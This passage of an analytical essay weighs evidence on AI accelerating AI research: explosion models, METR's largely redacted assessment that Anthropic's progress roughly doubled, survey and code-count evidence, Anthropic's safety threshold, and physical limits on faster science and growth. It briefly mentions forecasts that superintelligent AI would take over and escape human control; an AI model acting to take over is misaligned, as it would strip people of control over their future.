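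The model leaves out some factors that would make an explosion less likely, above all the compute needed for experiments. It also leaves out factors that would make one more likely. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would include this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. It also can't represent a company that has automated every task and so has no human bottleneck. The estimates support taking a software intelligence explosion seriously, but they are too weak to show whether one is more likely than not.

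### Automating software and chip research together

Tadepalli keeps the stock of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an economy in which progress in one field helps researchers in others, as in the loop between AI software and chips, and higher output pays for more research.

Progress in linked fields can accelerate even if it could not in any one of them alone. Suppose doubling cumulative research gives 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency, so software progress by itself would fade. If the same research effort also gives 0.4 of a doubling in chip performance, the amount of AI labour the company can run doubles 1.2 times. That is enough for progress to keep accelerating, provided the company can replace its chips as designs improve.

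In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, so the result is better read as a sign of very fast growth before then. Six years is also much longer than the one year in the claim about speed.

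If automation advances quickly enough, the conclusion holds even if there are some tasks AI can't do. According to Chan and colleagues, this is true in principle when AI takes over both software and hardware research, but there is little data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow the rest. For example, a company that automated 99% of chip research could still be delayed by the remaining 1%.

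### Waiting for a new model

Training a leading model currently takes about three months, and sometimes longer. Suppose a company spends three months on research and then three months training a model that uses the results, so a new model arrives every six months. If research becomes ten times as fast and training takes as long as before, the cycle falls to 3.3 months and new models arrive 1.8 times as often. Even if research took no time, they would arrive only twice as often unless training sped up too.

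In practice, companies do research while a model is training, which shortens the cycle but leaves less to gain from faster research alone. The limit of two applies to the number of generations, though, and each generation could improve on the last by more than before. A company whose AI made ten times as many discoveries in three months might put them all into the next model, but its AI researchers would not become more capable until that model was ready.

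Developers can get around this by shortening training. When software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute, and in about half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case in which software has to double in efficiency five times before research goes twice as fast. The developer then needs a sixth doubling to halve the training time. In the six-month cycle, each step would now take a month and a half, and new models would arrive twice as often. Acceleration would continue, but it would take about 20% longer because it needs six doublings instead of five.

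This works smoothly only if companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all research while training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the time until the model's equations produce infinite capability.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
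|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In rough models that Forethought published as a tentative research note, retraining makes a sudden explosion take two to three and a half times as long. It finishes in less than ten months after a 100-day start only with extreme inputs. These results suggest that the length of training runs could determine whether a software intelligence explosion fits into one year.

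Epoch AI found that the time spent training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach a practical limit of about nine months by around 2027. The limit exists because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had earlier put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

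The same reasoning suggests that training runs would get shorter if progress sped up. Suppose the useful work a chip does in training grows at a continuous yearly rate g, and each run keeps the methods it started with. A run that lasts s years and ends on a fixed date then does useful work proportional to s · e^(−gs), which is greatest when s is 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year, the best length is about eleven months. If g is ten times as high, the best length is about a month. But a run a tenth as long uses a tenth as much compute on the same chips, so the new methods have to make up for the lost compute before the company gets a better model.

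Companies can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. They can give it better tools, train it further on particular tasks or find cheaper ways to run it, and these changes can help before its successor finishes training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far this can go. Such improvements would matter most in the first months of an explosion, when full training runs were still long.

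### Experiments that have to follow one another

Some research takes time because each step depends on the result of the last. If a discovery requires ten experiments in sequence and each takes a week, the discovery takes ten weeks. With a thousand times as many chips, a company could pursue a thousand such discoveries at once, but none of them would finish sooner.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the usual growth models leave out limits on doing research in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he instead assumes that the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. Those means include faster chips, accurate simulations and software that coordinates AI agents.

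AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, but copies of the same AI tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. Better coordination could bring a large gain when AI first takes over research, but after that the company would have to keep finding ways to use more researchers at once.

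The outcome then depends on how fast those ways improve. If they keep up with the growth in AI research labour, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If they lag behind research labour but improve faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and finding when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

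Waiting time also changes what mathematical models of AI progress can predict. Toby Ord, a philosopher, notes that models of self-improving AI commonly use differential equations, in which the system's current ability determines how fast it improves. These equations can reach infinite progress on a definite date because they let the time between rounds of improvement shrink to zero. If every round took at least a month, there could be at most twelve in a year, so a century of AI progress in one year would require an average of more than eight years' progress per round.

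## What has been measured inside AI companies so far

To tell whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, outsiders need to know how fast a company's models are improving and how much the company's own AI contributes, but companies rarely publish either. In August 2026 Anthropic opened many of its internal records to METR, which published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

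### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it never asked to.

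METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a company would probably have to increase its inputs other than compute enormously to double its pace. After seeing the data, the team still did not fully agree, but most members settled on an acceleration factor of about 2, and they wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", such as a coding problem with a right answer.

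Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on the missing material. Much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team might have reached a different figure from the same records. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

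Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what rivals and investors learned.

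### From test scores to a rate of progress

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR plotted each model's score over time and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees got access. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points a year, the speed-up factor would be 1.9.

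METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier pace.

Anthropic put the factor at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies that model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), grants that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic's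 Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models make this single-jump reading harder to believe, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One of these assumptions concerns how much harder some tasks are than others. A model that goes from solving 60% of a set of tasks to solving 80% may have improved a little or a lot, depending on how hard the extra tasks were. When METR changed this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

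Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts an 80,000 Hours podcast, is more reassured by METR's checks. Rodriguez reports that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that nearly every version still gave a factor of about 2. This consistency makes it unlikely that one odd model or benchmark produced the result, but it is weaker evidence against a flaw that all the versions share, such as a baseline that was too low.

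METR suspects that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that earlier pace was 20% below the company's norm, recent progress would be only about 1.5 times the normal pace. The index could also exaggerate the acceleration because its tasks are easy to verify, and companies can train models directly on such tasks.

But the index could also miss progress. METR found signs that AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Rodriguez mentions mathematics, where the growth of AI's benchmark scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

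### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. One possible explanation from METR is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the later rise an illusion. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its progress look too small in the comparison. Rodriguez gives a slightly different version of the first explanation, that Anthropic may just have been catching up.

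Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different route. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and once he allows for it, the remaining scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are not the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact. He is right about how METR reasoned, but outsiders can assess only the unredacted part.

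The blogger nostalgebraist gives another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch AI's index, the industry's best models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models caused this speedup, and Anthropic's showed no such change that year. Anthropic's models had a speedup of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in the public data.

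nostalgebraist sees only one doubling of pace at each company, and suggests that Anthropic's may be the same reinforcement-learning gain, arriving a year later. If AI agents had doubled Anthropic's pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect Anthropic to have sped up twice. Nobody credited the 2024 break to coding agents, which were not good enough then.

METR had figures for training compute in each area, including reinforcement learning, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This rules out the simplest version of nostalgebraist's explanation. But Anthropic could have learned to get more out of reinforcement learning without increasing compute any faster than before. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It thinks they may have started the acceleration but do not explain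 why it lasted.

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of AI research treats efficiency and capability separately, checked METR's result against public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. The table lists the estimates.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace relative to its earlier pace | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
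| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models in the analysis | 1.4 |
| Ord, treating Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The public evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling. Readers who trust METR's reading of the redacted records have reason to estimate a speedup near 2x, while others might estimate closer to 1.5x.

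### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The guess is subjective, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

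The timing of the acceleration fits AI as a cause and nostalgebraist's explanation equally well. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But better reinforcement learning would have made Claude a better programmer and raised its benchmark scores in the same months, even if nobody at Anthropic had used it for research. What happened afterwards is more informative, but most of METR's evidence about that is redacted.

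The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, the increase is 1, and AI contributes 0.8 of it. If the contributions simply add up, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast.

Doubling overall progress may still have required a much larger increase in research. Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulations that chips and software had each supplied half of recent AI progress. If that holds for Anthropic and chips kept contributing at their old pace, software had to advance three times as fast for the total to double. In the Jones model, tripling that pace takes three times the research effort if researchers never duplicate one another's work, and about six times if λ is 0.6. On these assumptions, people and AI systems at Anthropic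 were together doing several times as much useful research as before.

### Staff reports and counts of code

Anthropic's staff report gains far larger than METR's estimate. In informal Slack polls, where they voted by clicking emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence.

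METR has reasons to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but it's still relevant that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

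*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025 to get newer figures. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably included those who would have gained the most from it, so the experiment likely understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. METR could not reliably measure how long each task took the participants who ran several AI agents at once.

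Anthropic's formal surveys have had problems too. In a review published in May, METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

Even if a report of 12-fold productivity is accurate, the company's overall pace may have only about doubled. Suppose AI makes tasks that took 60% of a project's time 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 40%, which could be spent waiting for training runs or on ideas that turn out not to work. The project then takes 45% as long, so the team can finish about 2.2 times as many projects in the same period.

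Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that each line was as good as before 2025 and that the same task took no more lines. Under that assumption, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption is a strong one. It would fail if, for example, a program that once took 100 lines now took 200, because half of the new code would add nothing.

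The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a more conservative estimate, made before Mythos was announced. It estimates that AI sped up research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. These figures cover only engineering, which is one part of research.

### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from start to finish under human supervision. By its own count, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement could have affected these figures.

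The figure seems hard to reconcile with what METR's interviewees said about AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by contributing entirely on its own. One possible explanation is that Claude leads many routine projects but few important ones, in which case a quarter of the projects could account for much less than a quarter of the progress. McCandlish's statement fits this explanation, since he read METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

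OpenAI has published less direct evidence of its rate of progress. The hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that runs coding models shows how fast its researchers have taken up AI, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. The Indian Express reports that the company believes it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody has published an outside assessment of OpenAI's pace comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

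### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic had set a threshold at 2, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned that by then it would have made its models much harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below that threshold.

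METR also read the private version of the report, which its staff found less certain than the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have informed readers better than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

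Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stood against its safety policy. Before Rodriguez had finished her account, the company stated in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but had not yet announced what it would do.

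A threshold at exactly 2 is hard to apply when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, because a company can honestly report that it is below the threshold until well after it has crossed it. Anthropic could avoid this by acting once there is, for example, a one-in-four chance that the factor has reached 2, though it might then tighten security some months before it had to.

### Bottlenecks and the missing loop

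METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence that any would prevent further progress within twelve months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

This weakens the claim that a shortage of compute already prevents AI from speeding up research. It is much less informative about a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period. A researcher with ten ideas a week instead of two needs more chips to test them. If Anthropic's supply had stopped growing in October 2025, the extra ideas might have had to wait to be tested.

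The case that no runaway loop exists yet therefore still largely holds. Cunningham and colleagues found the evidence on whether labour can replace compute inconclusive, and METR's assessment doesn't measure this either. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that AI agents working on a small model soon ran out of easy improvements. Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from people who used AI and could change direction when an approach stopped working, so it doesn't show that agents can now do the same without them. The randomised trials of labour and compute that Cunningham and colleagues proposed would test both points more directly than more benchmark scores would.

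Anthropic's description of its progress is consistent with this. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides its history into stages. Staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and then used agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The stage in which models build and train their successors, "closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

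A weaker loop probably exists already, in which Claude helps people improve Claude and the improved version helps them more. But a loop like this can speed up progress without causing runaway acceleration, which would require an r above 1 once AI does all the research.

### Why twice the pace may not keep rising

Three quite different histories would each give 1.9 years of progress in one year. The table gives progress in years at the old pace, and the last column assumes the same pattern continues.

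| What happened after October 2025 | First six months | Next six months | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout, with a one-off jump halfway | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| The pace rose to 1.9 at once and stayed there | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| The pace climbed in a straight line from 1 to 2.8 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 3.7 |

Ord sees a jump combined with a modest rise in the pace. nostalgebraist thinks the pace rose suddenly and then stayed roughly constant. An intelligence explosion would need something like the climbing pace. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and Rodriguez reports that it cannot rule out much faster progress within six months. But benchmark scores can hardly distinguish a steady pace of 1.9 from a climbing one so soon, because the two differ by at most about three months of progress at the old pace during the first twelve months in the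 table, and Anthropic finishes only a handful of models a year. The difference becomes large only in the following year.

Part of the gain from using AI may also be one-time. In the project where AI made 60% of the work 12 times as fast, doing that 60% instantly would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2 times to 2.5 times. The remaining 40% may be the work AI is worst at. The share of research that Claude leads could therefore be a better guide to the next few years than the speed-up so far, provided that share also covers the difficult work.

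Reinforcement learning might bring a temporary gain for a similar reason. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to it can raise that share fiftyfold, on top of the growth in its total compute. Once the share is 50%, it can at most double. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses this kind of argument to predict that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute. The length of task that AI can complete had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR's findings are evidence against a slowdown in 2026, at least at Anthropic, but they don't settle whether one will happen in 2027.

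### How forecasters read the evidence

How much people changed their forecasts depended largely on what they had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Zvi. Greenblatt now thinks he was seriously wrong, and says METR's report moved him a lot towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Zvi had already expected rapid acceleration and changed his view only slightly.

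Shlegeris has a very short timeline, but even he puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at only about one in three. He thinks AI would then probably take over. METR's assessment isn't enough to estimate the probability of superintelligence within the year, because the estimate also depends on whether the pace of progress will keep increasing, and the published data provide little evidence about that.

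Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining projects are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of projects. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the trend could slow well before 100%, even if the models keep improving at their current pace.

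Others compare events with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In the scenario, a speed-up as large as the one METR found comes in early 2027, which would put Anthropic a few months ahead of schedule. In the darker of its endings, AI is superintelligent by the end of that year and people have lost any real chance of controlling their future. Reaching one milestone early is some evidence for the scenario, but its later steps depend on AI taking over the research that people at Anthropic still direct.

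Advanced AI may not be decades away even if progress slows. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown but still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, because models would already have advanced so much before progress slowed.

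## Whether centuries of progress could fit into one year

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is the pace of AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden's estimates of how many years of progress might fit into one are about AI too. Progress in medicine, industry or living standards also depends on how quickly cells grow, builders finish factories and people change the way they work. AI systems far more capable than people could plan such work better, but they could not always speed it up.

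### What people have forecast

The best-known forecast for science is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology and neuroscience. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up.

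Amodei is "very skeptical" that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to the idea of a thousand years in five to ten. Both would require progress to speed up by a factor of at least 100, though fitting a century into one year would be harder if each advance takes a minimum amount of time, however many researchers work on it. Suppose a new kind of treatment requires four six-month rounds of experiments, one after another. Developing it would take at least two years. But in ten years, five such treatments could follow one another, each building on the last, and AI could pursue hundreds of these sequences at once.

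MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in less than a decade is more likely than not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they apply a model like the Jones model to technology as a whole. They calculate that for this to happen, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it has matched human research effort. That would bring more than 300 years of progress in ten years, if research required only thinking.

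Under the same kind of model, a century of progress could fit into one year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which multiplies it by about 50 over a century. If AI research effort grew fiftyfold every year, technology would eventually advance by about a century every year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario, AI research effort grows at least that fast. They do not conclude that a century of progress would fit into a year, and the model gives that conclusion little support because it leaves out experiments and equipment.

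To allow for experiments and equipment, they assume that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take ten times more research effort than the model implies. They still expect AI to supply far more than enough. But the factor of ten is a guess, and extra thinking does not shorten delays that have other causes.

| Forecast or possibility | Field | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's forecast of 50–100 years in 5–10 years | Biology and medicine | About 10 |
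| MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade | Technology as a whole | 10 |
| Their simple model in the conservative scenario | Technology as a whole | Over 30 |
| A thousand years in 5–10 years, which Amodei does not rule out | Biology and medicine | 100–200 |
| A century in one year | Any | 100 |
| Three centuries in one year | Any | 300 |

None of these writers argues that a century of technological progress could fit into one year. The closest claim is that factory output might one day double within weeks.

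### How a short delay limits a whole project

Suppose that nothing can shorten a fraction u of the time a project takes, and that AI does everything else k times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

As k grows, this approaches 1/u. With 10% of the time fixed, the limit is ten, as in the ten-day research project. Fitting a century of progress into a year requires the fixed part to be at most 1%, and fitting in three centuries requires it to be at most a third of 1%. The table applies this to some projects, using round numbers for their durations.

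| Project | Usual time | Fixed part | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very effective new drug | 10 years | 1 year of trials and approval | 10 times |
| A chip factory and its first chips | 3 years and 3 months | 3 months to make the first chips | 13 times |
| A mathematical proof that a program checks | 2 years | 1 hour | About 17,500 times |
| A mathematical proof that human referees check | 2 years and 6 months | 6 months of reading | 5 times |

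The year for the drug is based on Amodei's rough estimate for treatments that work very well. He also says regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine. That would raise the limit to a 60-fold speedup, but a 100-fold speedup would leave only about five weeks. People received the Pfizer vaccine in two doses three weeks apart, and the American regulator then wanted about two months of safety data. A five-week limit would have meant giving up most of that data.

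A hundredfold speedup would leave about 12 days for the whole chip factory project. Concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, and a batch of advanced chips takes roughly three months to go through the factory. AI might shorten both delays by finding faster materials and processes.

These limits apply to one project, or to a chain of projects in which each has to wait for the one before it. A field can make more progress in the same time if many of its projects are independent, since testing a thousand drugs side by side need not take longer than testing one. But much of a century's progress happens in sequence. For example, nobody could have started work on mRNA vaccines before biologists discovered mRNA.

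### Experiments on living things

Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up in biology rests on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He expects that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in other organisms. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another.

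Better thinking could have shortened the delay before CRISPR, for example, but the right connection is easier to recognise in hindsight. AI might propose a thousand equally promising connections, and biologists or robots would have to test them to find the few that work. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years.

Simulation could replace some of this work. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken enormous effort to measure in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has comparable data on how the whole human body responds to new drugs, and collecting it would require many of the slow experiments that a simulation is supposed to replace.

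More effective drugs would also speed up trials. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, which need many patients to show a small benefit. A trial that needs about 1,500 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% would need about 40 in each if the rate rose to 80%. Researchers could recruit these smaller groups much faster, and AI could run many such trials in parallel. But patients would still take as long to recover, and small trials can miss rare side effects.

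The delay is longest for treatments against ageing. Amodei hopes that researchers will find measurable signs of ageing that show early whether a treatment works. Even so, he admits that people might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts without yet knowing it. His forecast of a tenfold speed-up in biology is plausible, if optimistic about how well new treatments will work. Nobody has explained how researchers could complete the necessary experiments in one year, as a hundredfold speed-up would require.

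### Machines that build machines

A century of economic growth at 2% a year multiplies output by about 7.2 (1.02^100). To fit that into one year, the economy would have to grow by about 620%, doubling roughly every four months. Three centuries of such growth in one year would multiply output by about 380.

| Growth in one year | Equivalent years of growth at 2% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 22% | 10 |
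| 30% | 13 |
| 100% | 35 |
| 620% | 100 |

More output isn't the same as better technology. An economy could grow sevenfold by building more of last year's machines.

The main argument for such growth is that robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power stations and factories they need. Today an economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers to use them. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, that limit would disappear and the economy could keep reproducing itself.

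In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works on pandemic preparedness, estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could expand. Using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, he finds that physical output would double about once a year instead of once every few decades. By the arithmetic above, this would be about 35 years of growth in one year.

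Suppose an economy's buildings and machines are worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of them wear out each year. If the economy used all its output to build more of them, they would grow by 35% a year and double in a little over two years. To double every year, it would need machines that produce much more relative to their cost, perhaps by running day and night. To fit a century of growth into one year, buildings and machines would have to produce about twice their own value in new buildings and machines every year, and each new one would have to start work almost immediately.

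Binder discusses his estimate in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview for Forethought's podcast. According to Forethought, he finds roughly annual doubling even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure would make sense in a fast-growing economy. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. That seems right, because input-output tables describe an economy that still depends on human workers, and Binder has to assume that machines can replace them.

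Robot production also starts from a low level. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies a lot by type of robot. Output can't rise much above its current trend until companies build new factories. Most components are easy enough to get, but the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, would currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is roughly 30 times current output, or about five doublings. If production doubled every four months, it would reach this limit in less than two years, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

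Growth could speed up after that. The forum post *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The economy would then take four and a half years to pass the rate needed for a century of growth in a year.

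In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill go further and discuss the case for output doubling every week. They describe an industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite living things, such as duckweed, which can double in about two days, as evidence that very fast growth is physically possible. But duckweed is a tiny plant that finds everything it needs in the pond, and it stops spreading once it covers the surface. Its growth shows that physics allows fast reproduction, but not that an economy making chips, steel and medicines could match it.

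### Materials and energy

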